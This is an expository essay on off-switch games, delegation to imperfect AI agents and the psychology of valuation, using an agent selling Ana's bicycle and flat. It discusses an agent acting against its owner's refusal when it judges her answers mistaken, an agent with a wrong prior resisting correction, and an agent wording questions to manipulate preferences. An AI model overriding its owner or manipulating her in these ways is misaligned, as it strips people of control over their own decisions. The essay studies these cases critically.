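The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that uncertainty gives an agent a weaker reason to defer than it seems. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by half a point, and if Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking.

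This seems to conflict with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off on average. Neth explains that Good's decision maker can do as it likes after hearing the answer, while a robot that defers has to obey. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening, because he will book the hotel whatever she says. Similarly, an agent that thought Ana's answers about the bicycle were wrong 45% of the time would calculate that it should sell even after she said no.

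Few owners would accept that. Ana's refusal is evidence about her floor, but it is also a decision about her own property, which she is entitled to get wrong. An agent that must always obey a refusal must also obey mistaken ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally. But the rule also protects Ana when the agent's model is bad, and she usually can't tell whether it is.

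Sometimes neither side knows enough to decide alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

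| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", her best policy is to agree only when she has version 2.0, which earns them 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. But if the assistant could tell her which version the code was for, she would always answer correctly and they would earn 2. So before an agent skips a question, it should check whether it could ask a better one. If Ana's backup log shows that last night's copy failed, the agent should tell her so when it asks about the folder.

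### Delegating to an imperfect agent

Ana also has to decide whether to let the agent act for her. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as another decision under uncertainty. People often delegate to someone who doesn't quite share their aims because that person knows more, as when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. The framework weighs an agent's value alignment (how closely its aims match those of the person delegating), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which actions and opportunities are open to it).

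If the agent shares Ana's aims, she should prefer its choice to her own in every possible decision only if she totally trusts its beliefs. For example, if she learned that it expected the bicycle to fetch at least $350, she would have to expect at least $350 too, and the same would have to hold for any other quantity. Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for when the agent's aims may differ from hers. If she learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, it would have to share any preference she then had for one action over another.

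Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. Someone who knows nothing about the weather should let this forecaster bet on rain for her, because its bets are never worse than hers and sometimes better. But if she could hear the forecasts herself, she would bet more boldly than the forecaster does.

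Better information doesn't always make up for different aims. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She always opens it, and earns 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but he judges every amount as if it were either 4 higher or 3 lower, with equal probability. If he decides for her, she earns about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. In another example, Bob has the same aims and beliefs as Alice, but can also open two boxes that she can't, neither of which can produce a loss. When every box is equally likely to come up, he averages 1.90 and she averages 0.67. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged a fee of 1.

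For Ana, reach might mean more buyers. Suppose she can't find anyone who will pay more than $350, so she keeps the bicycle. An agent that earns a commission advertises more widely, but acts as if her floor were $370 instead of $400. If its best offer is equally likely to be $380 or $450, it will accept either, and she will lose $20 or gain $50. On average she is $15 better off. This gives her no reason to let the agent tidy her drive, where it could destroy the photographs if it undervalued them in the same way. She can test how well an agent sells by giving it a few cheap things to sell, but as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

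### Owners who refuse any exchange rate

So far the agent has been uncertain about a number, but Ana might say that she can't compare her photographs with money at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses a small improvement to distinguish this from indifference. If Ana were exactly indifferent between the photographs and some large sum, adding $100 to the sum would persuade her to take the money. If she still can't choose, she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good, and her preferences are incomplete.

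An agent that insists on an answer from Ana may misunderstand her. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has two concerns, each consistent in itself, but no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If Ana has to choose, she may give more weight to money today and more to her family's history tomorrow. The agent would see her reverse her choice and conclude that she makes mistakes. If it were also sure it knew what she wanted, it would have no reason to consult her again. The same problem affects chatbot training when raters have to pick one of two replies and can't say they are unable to compare them.

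They propose letting people give that answer. The agent then keeps a separate score for each concern and replaces the status quo only with something better. In the version of the model where "better" means higher on at least one score and lower on none, Ana's agent would never trade the photographs for money but would accept an offer to scan them for free. A rule that favours the status quo can still go wrong when the status quo is getting worse, for example because the drive is wearing out.

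Ana could also mean that no sum would ever be enough. Ordinary utilities can't express this because they are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any loss. Benavoli and colleagues met the same difficulty in designing a robot that would always obey an instruction to shut down. If obeying earns a large but finite bonus, enough unfinished tasks will outweigh it. If the bonus is infinite, the robot can't compare two ways of doing its work, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 7. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares options first on obedience and considers the tasks only to break a tie.

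An agent could put the survival of the photographs first and money second in the same way, but strict priorities work badly when actions carry risk. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot whose highest rule is not to kill might refuse to drive anywhere, since any journey could cause a fatal accident. An agent that put the photographs before everything else would spend all of Ana's savings on more backups. She doesn't want that, because she would pay at most $2,000 to recover the photographs if she lost them. A strict priority describes her wishes poorly, but it works well as a limit on what the agent may do, such as never deleting an only copy without her explicit consent. That rule is clear enough to follow, and the researchers think an instruction to shut down is better suited to strict priority than vaguer moral rules are, because it is clear too.

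### Where the probabilities come from

All the figures for the bicycle depend on the agent's belief that Ana's floor is $250 with probability 0.8. Neth objects that researchers turned to uncertainty because nobody could write down a person's reward function correctly, and that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. If the agent put the probability at 0.99, asking would be worth only $1.80, and it would probably sell without consulting her. If it ruled out $500, asking would be worth nothing, and it would never discover its mistake. *The Veto Variable* cites a similar finding by Ryan Carey, that an agent with the wrong prior can resist correction even in an assistance game.

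Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a designer could start from market research on the agent's customers. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one of little use. In their simulations, the agent was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring.

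A rough prior is often good enough. If an interruption costs Ana $10, asking about the $320 offer is worthwhile whenever the probability that her floor is $250 is between about 14% and 94%. An agent needs very little evidence to know that the probability is in that range. Benavoli and colleagues also found that crude estimates of uncertainty are much better than none. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's utility from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three approximate ways of representing uncertainty, with fairly small differences among them.

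A commenter in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a discussion of Russell's book, raises the opposite worry, that an agent which had learned everything about a person would have no further reason to defer to her. Such an agent would gain nothing by asking her questions. But Ana's floor can fall by $250 when she decides to emigrate, so what the agent knew last month may be wrong today. Its range of valuations should widen as time passes, and most of all when it sees evidence that her plans have changed, such as a one-way ticket.

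### If there is no floor to be uncertain about

Psychologists who think that people construct their valuations have a more basic objection to assistance games, which assume that the reward function is fixed from the start and that the person knows it. If Ana would find any floor between $300 and $500 reasonable, she doesn't know of one true floor that she could tell the agent. It also makes no sense to say that her answers about a $320 offer are wrong one time in five, because there is no true floor to check them against.

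Part of the approach still works. The agent doesn't need to ask about offers far outside her range. For offers within it, the agent can treat her preferences as incomplete and keep the bicycle unless she decides to sell. If she says yes, the agent has permission to accept $320, which is a good reason to ask. But the agent shouldn't conclude that her floor had been below $320 all along, or use her answer to justify selling something similar for her next year.

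The objection is stronger against the value of asking, because the calculation assumes that a question doesn't change Ana's preferences. Neth mentions that a proposal might change what a person wants, and that an agent could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose Ana would have settled on a floor of $500, but the agent words its question so that she settles on $250. It then sells the bicycle for $320 and records a gain of $70. If it had asked honestly, it would have kept the bicycle and recorded no gain.

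## How stable valuations are across time, wording and ownership

If Ana has one settled valuation of her bicycle, she should name about the same price whether she is buying or selling it, regardless of any number someone has just mentioned to her. She should also name about the same price six months later if nothing relevant has changed. Economists and psychologists have tested each of these predictions, mostly with lottery tickets, wine, chocolates and computer accessories, which are cheap enough for participants to buy and sell for real.

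### Buying prices and selling prices

The gap that appeared in the mug experiments is common. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that measured both willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) for the same good. On average, people asked about 3.3 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. For environmental goods the ratio was about 6.2.

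The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for things that no market supplies, as standard theory predicts. It was also smaller when people had experience valuing the good and when the procedure gave them a reason to answer honestly. Both findings support Plott's claim that practice and incentives remove errors. But Tunçel and Hammitt concluded that experimental and survey methods do not explain the whole gap. They also found a smaller gap in studies of students, so campus experiments may understate it for other people.

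An agent could correct for a large gap between selling and buying prices if the gap were predictable. If everyone asked 3.3 times what they would pay, the agent could find out Ana's buying price and multiply it by 3.3. This works only if the people who would pay the most for a thing would also demand the most to part with it. Most experiments can't show whether this is true, because one group buys and another sells.

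Chapman and colleagues asked the same people for both selling and buying prices. The polling company YouGov ran their surveys on representative samples of American adults. In a typical question, participants owned a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. They went down a list of sums and said whether they would sell or keep the ticket at each one. The sum at which they switched gave their selling price. In another part of the survey, they started with 10,000 points and used a similar list to show how much they would pay for the same ticket. Everyone priced two tickets as both seller and buyer, in random order, and the researchers paid them according to one or two of their choices.

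The average selling price was 90% of the ticket's average payout, and the average buying price was 68%. Most people (58%) asked more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it, but 12% named the same price in both roles and 30% asked less than they would pay. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the cases where people asked less, because people who did this with one ticket had a 65% chance of doing it with the other.

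The first three surveys covered 3,000 people, and the researchers questioned 1,465 of them again six months later. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, reported how closely the answers agreed. A correlation of 1 means that one answer predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

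| Answers compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Selling prices for two tickets, same survey | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Buying prices for two tickets, same survey | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Buying and selling price for one ticket, same survey | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Selling price for one ticket, six months apart | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Buying price for one ticket, six months apart | 0.26 to 0.29 |

People who asked a high price for one ticket usually asked a high price for the other, and the same was true of the prices they would pay. But what someone would pay for a ticket barely predicted what they would sell it for.

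Noisy answers can't explain why buying and selling prices are almost uncorrelated. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, but the size of this effect can be estimated from how consistent each kind of price is. Consistency was about 0.70 for selling prices and 0.75 for buying prices, so if the two would be perfectly correlated without the noise, the observed correlation should be about √(0.70 × 0.75), or 0.72. Across all 4,000 people in the later paper it was −0.08, or −0.11 after correcting for error. Excluding the fastest tenth of participants, or those who had chosen an option that was plainly worse than the alternative, hardly changed the result.

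The correlation was positive in a few groups. It was 0.32 among about the top 5% of scorers on a short intelligence test, and 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh. Five earlier studies, with a total of 790 participants, gave 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.32 means that buying prices account for about a tenth of the variation in selling prices.

If these results applied to bicycles, an agent that knew only what Ana would pay for one should largely ignore that figure when selling hers. It would do about as well to assume that she wanted the same price as the average owner. But the correlations compare different people's prices for the same thing. Ana's buying prices may still help the agent tell which of her possessions matter most to her, since someone who would pay $220 for a bicycle and $3 for a coffee is unlikely to sell the bicycle for less than the coffee.

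The correlation is probably higher for bicycles than for lottery tickets. Few people are fond of a lottery ticket or have a special use for one, so their prices for it differ mainly because their attitudes to risk differ. A keen cyclist would probably both pay more for a bicycle and ask more for it than someone who takes the bus. The lottery surveys can't show how much this raises the correlation.

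### Why the two prices might be unrelated

Kahneman and his colleagues attributed the gap between buying and selling prices to loss aversion. If they were right, the people who most dislike gambles that could lose them money should also have the largest gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways and found no such link in the general population. On one measure, more loss-averse people had smaller gaps. Two of those researchers, Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, had earlier found the predicted link among Brown University students, and a separate team found it for a physical object in a German sample. Loss aversion may explain some people's gaps, but it explains the gap for lotteries in the general population poorly.

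People's selling prices correlated with their certainty equivalents for other gambles, which are the sure sums they considered as good as those gambles. Their buying prices correlated instead with their answers when they were given a sure sum and asked how large a prize would make a gamble equally attractive. Both kinds of question should measure the same attitude to risk, but the answers to the two were almost unrelated.

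This may be because people treat whatever the question holds fixed as something they already own. Naming a certainty equivalent is then like selling the gamble, whereas starting with a sure sum is like using it to buy one. When the agent asked Ana what certain price would be as good as an offer that might fall through, it was in effect asking her to sell a gamble, so her answer of $307,000 may be a poor guide to how much she would risk of money she already had in the bank.

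Chapman and colleagues discuss several theories that would allow buying and selling prices to vary independently. In one, people are unsure what a thing is worth to them and act cautiously. Someone who thinks an object could be worth anything from $2 to $5 will not sell it for less than $5 or pay more than $2. Ana's $220 and $400 would then be the ends of a single range. If some people are unsure mainly about how low a value could be and others about how high, buying and selling prices need not be correlated across people.

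Another theory is that people have a single value for an item but also dislike bad deals. An owner to whom a bicycle is worth $220 might turn down $250 because bicycles like it sell for $300. Her buying price would then show what the bicycle was worth to her, and her selling price what she considered a fair deal. This doesn't fit Ana, who would refuse $350, unless she thinks $400 is a fair price.

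An agent should act differently under each theory. If Ana is unsure what the bicycle is worth, the agent should let her decide on any offer between $220 and $400. If she only dislikes bad deals, she would be better off accepting $250, though she might resent an agent that accepted it for her. The surveys don't show which theory is right.

The results are strong evidence against the simplest stable-valuation view, in which a single number determines every price a person is willing to pay or accept. A version with separate buying and selling valuations fits the results better, because people were consistent within each role. The view that people form valuations when asked can explain why the role matters so much, since owners and buyers think of different things. But it must also explain why people who ask a lot for one ticket also ask a lot for the next.

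### Six months later

Chapman and colleagues describe people's prices as relatively stable over time. After correcting for error, the correlation between answers six months apart was 0.33 for selling prices and 0.34 for buying prices. Other economic measures were about as stable, with correlations of 0.33 for patience about money, 0.33 to 0.37 for other measures of attitudes to risk, and 0.50 for how much people gave away when they could share a sum with someone else.

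For an agent relying on an old answer, however, this is not very stable. Suppose owners of bicycles like Ana's have an average floor of $300, with a standard deviation of $80, and that Ana says hers is $400. The best prediction of her next answer starts at the average and moves towards $400 in proportion to the correlation. If bicycles behaved like the lottery tickets, the agent's estimates would be roughly these:

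| What the agent has to go on | Correlation | Best estimate | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the average for other owners | none | $300 | $80 |
| Her answer to a similar question the same day | 0.70 | $370 | $57 |
| Her answer from six months ago | 0.25 | $325 | $77 |

The old answer reduces the typical error by only about $3. The agent would need to ask her again or, better, find out whether anything had changed since. Her attachment to a bicycle she rides every day may well last longer than her opinion of a lottery ticket, in which case an old answer about the bicycle would be more useful.

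People may have given different answers after six months because their circumstances had changed, which would be consistent with stable valuations. Someone who has lost a job, for example, may reasonably prefer cash to a gamble. But coherent arbitrariness would also produce close agreement within a survey and much weaker agreement between surveys. If a person settled on a price for the first ticket more or less by chance and then priced the second to match, the two answers would agree that day. Six months later, the person might start from a different price. The correction for error can't remove this effect because it removes only mistakes that affect just one of the two tickets.

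An agent could therefore ask Ana the same question five times in an afternoon, get nearly the same answer each time, and still predict poorly what she would say in the spring or what she would say as a buyer. Only 101 people gave the same prices for the first ticket in both surveys, half a year apart. Even among them, the correlation between buying and selling prices was 0.10, which is not significantly different from zero.

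Preferences can also shift within a single decision. The psychologist Dan Simon and his colleagues studied people choosing between job offers that differed in features such as salary and commute. As people came to favour one offer, they began to rate its good features as more important and its bad ones as less important. These shifts faded after the decision.

This gives some support to both sides. People adjusted their preferences to fit the choice they were making, as psychologists who believe in constructed preferences would expect. But the adjustments were temporary, which suggests that people also had more lasting preferences to return to. If Ana has just chosen the buyer who can complete quickly, she may tell the agent that an early date matters enormously. The agent should ask her again on another day before using that answer to choose between other offers.

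### Anchoring after the first experiments

In the original social security experiment, students with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. Later experimenters have usually found smaller effects, and some have found none.

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated an anchoring experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer gave each student a random number from 0 to 99. The students said whether they would sell each of six goods at that price, and then named the lowest price they would take. The correlations between the random number and the lowest price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. For five of the goods, students with the highest numbers asked only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those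 with the lowest.

The exception was a financial calculator, for which the ratio was about three. That result was probably chance, because when Fudenberg and colleagues asked a new group what they would pay, students with high numbers offered less for the calculator than those with low numbers. The correlations in the new group were close to zero for all six goods. In another experiment, 108 students priced lottery tickets, and the random number had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that anchoring is real but small, and that it may disappear when people are familiar with what they are pricing.

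Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with unpleasant noises and reported that it failed to replicate. In their version, people who first considered 50 cents asked for about 29% more than those who first considered 10 cents. This difference was roughly half the original effect and was not statistically significant.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in a 2013 post on their blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new experiment was too imprecise to support this conclusion. Its result was compatible with no effect, but also with a percentage effect much larger than the original one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. Rounding could also have hidden an effect, because someone who would otherwise have moved from 3 cents to 6 might have rounded both figures to 5. The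 reply shows that this replication is weak evidence against the original effect, but it doesn't establish that the original effect was the right size.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results varied so much. Earlier experiments had differed in how they recruited people and where they got their random numbers. Some participants may also have thought their social security digits meant something, as about a third did in a 1999 experiment. Yoon and colleagues therefore recruited 116 students, some in class and some by email, and drew their anchors from either their social security numbers or a shuffled deck of numbered cards.

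The anchors had about the same effect in every condition. An extra dollar on the anchor raised the average price a student would pay by 19 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 26 cents. In a second experiment, presenting the task as a class exercise rather than as academic research made no difference. The researchers still found anchoring in a third experiment, which used a different anchor for each product and asked some students to recall what they had paid for similar things.

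If the effect of 19 cents per dollar applied to bicycles, an agent that opened with $250 instead of $450 would lower Ana's figure by about $38. That could decide whether she accepts an offer close to her floor, but it is far smaller than the threefold differences in the original experiment. A very low or very high opening figure would probably have less effect per dollar. When Yoon and colleagues compared studies, anchoring was stronger where the anchors covered more of the range of prices people would otherwise have named.

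*On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger experiment that found no anchoring effect. Each of 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Students whose rolls were in the top fifth asked for €6.74 on average, and those in the bottom fifth asked for €6.29. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with an interval from −10 to 14 cents. This makes an effect as large as Yoon and colleagues' 19 cents unlikely in this setting.

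Nobody has fully explained the difference. Knowing that the anchor was random doesn't explain it well, because the students in Amsterdam could see that theirs was random, but so could the students who drew cards from a deck. Whether the students were buying or selling doesn't explain it well either. The Amsterdam students were selling and Yoon's were buying, and across 53 studies of anchoring on prices, buyers were more susceptible than sellers, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on buyers. The average effect across those 53 studies was moderate. That average is a better guide than any single experiment, although it hides the differences between them.

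Ioannidis and colleagues also let the students trade the wine with one another, in markets of two or eight people, and then asked for their prices again. The prices within each group had become more alike, so they partly depended on whom the students had traded with. Other traders' behaviour had more influence in the larger markets. Plott claims that markets help people discover what they want, but if the students had only been discovering their own tastes, they would have had no particular reason to move towards whichever prices happened to be common in their group. They may have treated other people's bids as evidence of the wine's quality, which would be sensible for someone who knew little about it.

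The broadest review of anchoring covers judgements of every kind, not only prices. Its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, pools 2,603 results and finds that answers given after high and low anchors differ by 0.82 standard deviations on average, a large effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduces it only slightly. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports evidence that the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

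The weak effects in the pricing experiments are therefore less surprising, because those experiments usually combined random numbers with real money. These results favour the stable-valuation view over the idea that any number can set the price of an ordinary good. They are weaker evidence about the numbers an agent would normally mention to Ana, such as a buyer's offer or the price of a similar bicycle, because those numbers are relevant to her decision.

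A relevant number can also give Ana a good reason to change her answer. Suppose she lowers her floor from $400 to $330 after the agent tells her bicycles like hers sell for $300. The figure may have swayed her, or she may have realised she could replace hers at a profit. The agent can ask whether she would buy a replacement. If she says yes, she has a reason for the lower floor. If she says no other bicycle would do, the $300 price should have made little difference, and the agent should not treat $330 as settled.

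## Whether structured procedures reduce error

Many of the experiments on anchors and on buying and selling prices asked people for a single figure with little preparation, which decision analysts advise against. Experimenters have also tested many of the questions that analysts ask instead, and people make systematic errors in answering those too. Some remedies for these errors work much better than others.

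Testing whether a procedure reduces error requires a standard for what counts as an error. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic difference between a person's answer and the correct answer given by a formal rule. If Ana estimates the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, her answer can be compared with the 25% given by probability theory. But no rule gives the amount she should give up to sell her flat five months sooner. Experimenters therefore check whether her answers are consistent with each other, whether her valuation stays the same when the method or irrelevant details of the question change, and whether she stands by it later.

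None of these standards is reliable on its own. Answers can be consistent because they all started from the same anchor, and two methods can agree because both miss the same thing. People's later behavior is a better test. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) describes a 1980 study in which Wright and Kriewall asked high-school students about colleges a year in advance. Some students first read a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers were better predictors of where they applied than the other students' answers were. Preparation therefore seems to help people report lasting preferences, although it may also have influenced where these students applied.

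### Errors that logic can correct

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt distinguish biases that are easy to correct from those that persist. The easy ones are mistakes in reasoning that people recognise when someone points them out. For example, Ana might think a buyer is more likely to be a lawyer who will get a mortgage than to be someone of any occupation who will get one. Few people insist on such an answer once they see that the second group includes everyone in the first. Similarly, an agent can keep money Ana has already spent on the flat from affecting the sale by leaving it out of the calculation.

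The persistent biases, such as anchoring and forgetting an objective, come from automatic associations or from the way people turn feelings into numbers. Knowing about these biases does little to prevent them.

The review puts the endowment effect in the easy group and suggests correcting it by showing people the argument that their highest buying price and lowest selling price should converge. This seems too optimistic, because Ana could accept the argument and still not know whether to lower her $400 selling price or raise her $220 buying price. Standard theory also doesn't require the two prices to be close for her photographs.

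Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all motivational biases hard to correct. These are biases in which people's judgements lean towards what they want. Suppose Ana likes the young couple who offered $308,000 for the flat in one month. She may give an early date more points so that their offer wins. They found only anecdotal evidence that people tilt an analysis towards a favourite option like this. The usual remedy is to consult several people with different opinions, which suits a public agency better than a single owner. Ana's agent should ask whether she would like the couple to have the flat. If she would, the agent can add that missing reason to her list and count it openly, instead of letting it distort the points she gives the date.

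An agent can check for wishful thinking about facts by asking about a bet. If Ana says there is an even chance that the couple's bank will approve their mortgage, the agent can ask which side of an even bet she would take. If she would much rather bet on a refusal, her estimate was too high. Experts who are asked this question usually prefer one side, and the review reports that analysts can then easily persuade them to revise the estimate.

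### Listing what matters

People often overlook objectives that matter to them until someone shows them a list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 62 MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, and marked the ones that matched something they had written. They ticked 13.6 on average, but only 6.0 of these matched. When they ranked the objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

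The students might have ranked their own ideas highly to look competent, so in a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked the objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. This time 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first. In a third study, 28 students who were looking for summer internships had a week to think, with a reminder partway through. On average, they still came up with only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 and their own 7.4.

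A psychologist who thinks preferences are constructed could object that the master list put these objectives into the students' heads. When the researchers in the internship study added an objective nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, the students rated it only 2.9, so they were not calling everything important. But this doesn't show that the objectives they ticked had mattered to them beforehand. That may not matter much for an agent. If Ana sees "a buyer who will look after the garden" on a list, says it matters to her, and says so again next week, the agent should take it into account whether or not it mattered to her before she saw the list.

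Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, compared ways to help people identify objectives they had left out. They asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship, and the average list had 6.4. Each student then received one of six prompts. All but the plainest prompt began by explaining that people usually miss more than half of their objectives and can find more if they think harder.

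| Prompt | Average number added |
| --- | --- |
| Review the list and add anything missing (no explanation) | 0.55 |
| Explanation, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Explanation, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Explanation, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Explanation, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Explanation, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

Overall, the students considered the added objectives as important as the original ones. "Have you forgotten anything?" is a poor question for finding missing objectives, because only a fifth of the students who were asked a version of it added any. Telling people that their list is probably half finished works much better.

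Giving people examples can make them miss more objectives. In another of these experiments, with 158 MBA students, some received four sample objectives to get them started. They later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 among students who had no help. The samples seem to have kept them thinking about similar objectives. An agent that asks Ana what she wants from the sale, "for example, a good price", may get a narrower answer than one that asks without giving an example.

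These experiments measured how complete and important the lists were. They did not test whether people with longer lists made better choices.

### Drawing the value function

Midvalue splitting usually begins with a suggestion from the analyst, which can act as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) tested this with 320 people in six European countries. Participants imagined renting a flat for €700 to €1,500 a month, 5 to 20 kilometres from work. The researchers started one group with a high rent, €1,340, and asked whether a drop from €1,500 to €1,340 or one from €1,340 to €700 would justify a larger increase in commuting distance. They asked again with €1,180, then had people name the rent that would make the two drops equally valuable. A second group answered the same questions with €860 and then €1,020.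 Two more groups saw one low and one high figure, in opposite orders, and the last group saw none.

The table gives the average midvalue as a fraction of the range, where 0 is the lowest rent or shortest distance and 1 is the highest or longest.

| Starting point | Rent | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
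| High | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The low and high groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for distance, which researchers usually call medium effects. Over the full range of rents, the difference is about €56 a month.

Sun and colleagues describe leaving out the starting point as a remedy. The group without one is also the best guide to what people say when nobody steers them. Compared with that group's answers, the low start hardly changed what people said, and the high start caused most of the distortion. Showing both a low and a high figure brought answers to within 0.03 of the unprompted ones. The evidence is clearer for rent than for distance, where the differences among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance.

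The usual consistency check misses a shifted midvalue. In this check, the person judges whether moving from the quarter point to the midvalue is worth as much as moving from the midvalue to the three-quarter point. Someone with a shifted midvalue will tend to place the other two points around it, so their answers will be consistent.

In a stricter check, before drawing the value functions, each participant described a flat they considered exactly as good as two others, which were both bound to score 0.5. If the value functions were accurate, the third flat should have scored 0.5 too. It averaged 0.52 in the low group, 0.59 in the high group and 0.54 in the group with no starting point, where only 18% of people produced a score of 0.5. So even without an anchor, people's value functions didn't match their own comparisons of whole flats, and the experiment can't show which was wrong.

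Ana's range for the completion date is five months, so a shift of 0.05, like the one for distance, would be about a week. Moving her midvalue a week earlier would turn the three-month offer's $200 lead into a deficit of about $330. Sun and colleagues warn that options often score so closely that small shifts can change their order. But when the scores are that close, choosing the wrong offer costs Ana very little, while errors in the weights can cost her far more.

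### Setting the weights

Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, report that people adjust an attribute's weight too little when its range changes, an error called range insensitivity. The error is large when an analyst simply asks how important each attribute is, and smaller when people use swing weights or name trade-offs.

If Ana keeps the date at 60 points after the $340,000 offer instead of lowering it to 30, the agent will value selling five months sooner at $24,000, twice what it is worth to her. Suppose that the $340,000 buyer needs six months and another buyer offers $320,000 in one month. To Ana, the quick sale is as good as $332,000 in six months, so she should take the $340,000. The agent would treat the quick sale as equal to $344,000 and accept the $320,000 offer, leaving her $8,000 worse off by her own valuation. Lowering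 the date to just 45 points would have prevented this mistake, because the agent would then treat the quick sale as equal to $338,000.

An agent can avoid much of this by recording, instead of Ana's points, what she would pay for an earlier date, which is $2,400 a month. That figure doesn't depend on the highest offer. But people who answer in dollars tend to give money extra weight, the compatibility effect that Slovic and his colleagues found, so the agent should check the figure by asking her to choose between two complete offers.

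People also spread weights too evenly, which researchers call the equalizing bias. In the related splitting bias, people give an objective more total weight when an analyst divides it into parts. For example, someone looking for a flat may give more weight to its character if the analyst asks separately about the neighbourhood and the look of the building. Jacobi and Hobbs suggested in 2007 that people begin by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little.

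Suppose the agent lists the price of Ana's flat alongside three reasons to sell early: the moving date, the cost of two homes and the worry of leaving a flat empty. If she gave all four the same number of points, the date would have three times the weight of the price, and five months would be worth $60,000. Few people would divide the points so evenly, but a remedy for one bias can worsen another. The prompts that help Ana remember her objectives also lengthen the list, and every extra item about the date takes weight away from the price. The agent should encourage a long list and then merge the items that overlap before asking about weights.

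Analysts also recommend ranking objectives before weighting them, and weighting broad groups of objectives before the individual objectives in each group. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that weighting in groups generally makes the weights less equal. This is an improvement only if the equal weights were wrong, so the procedure should still let people give equal weight to things they care about equally.

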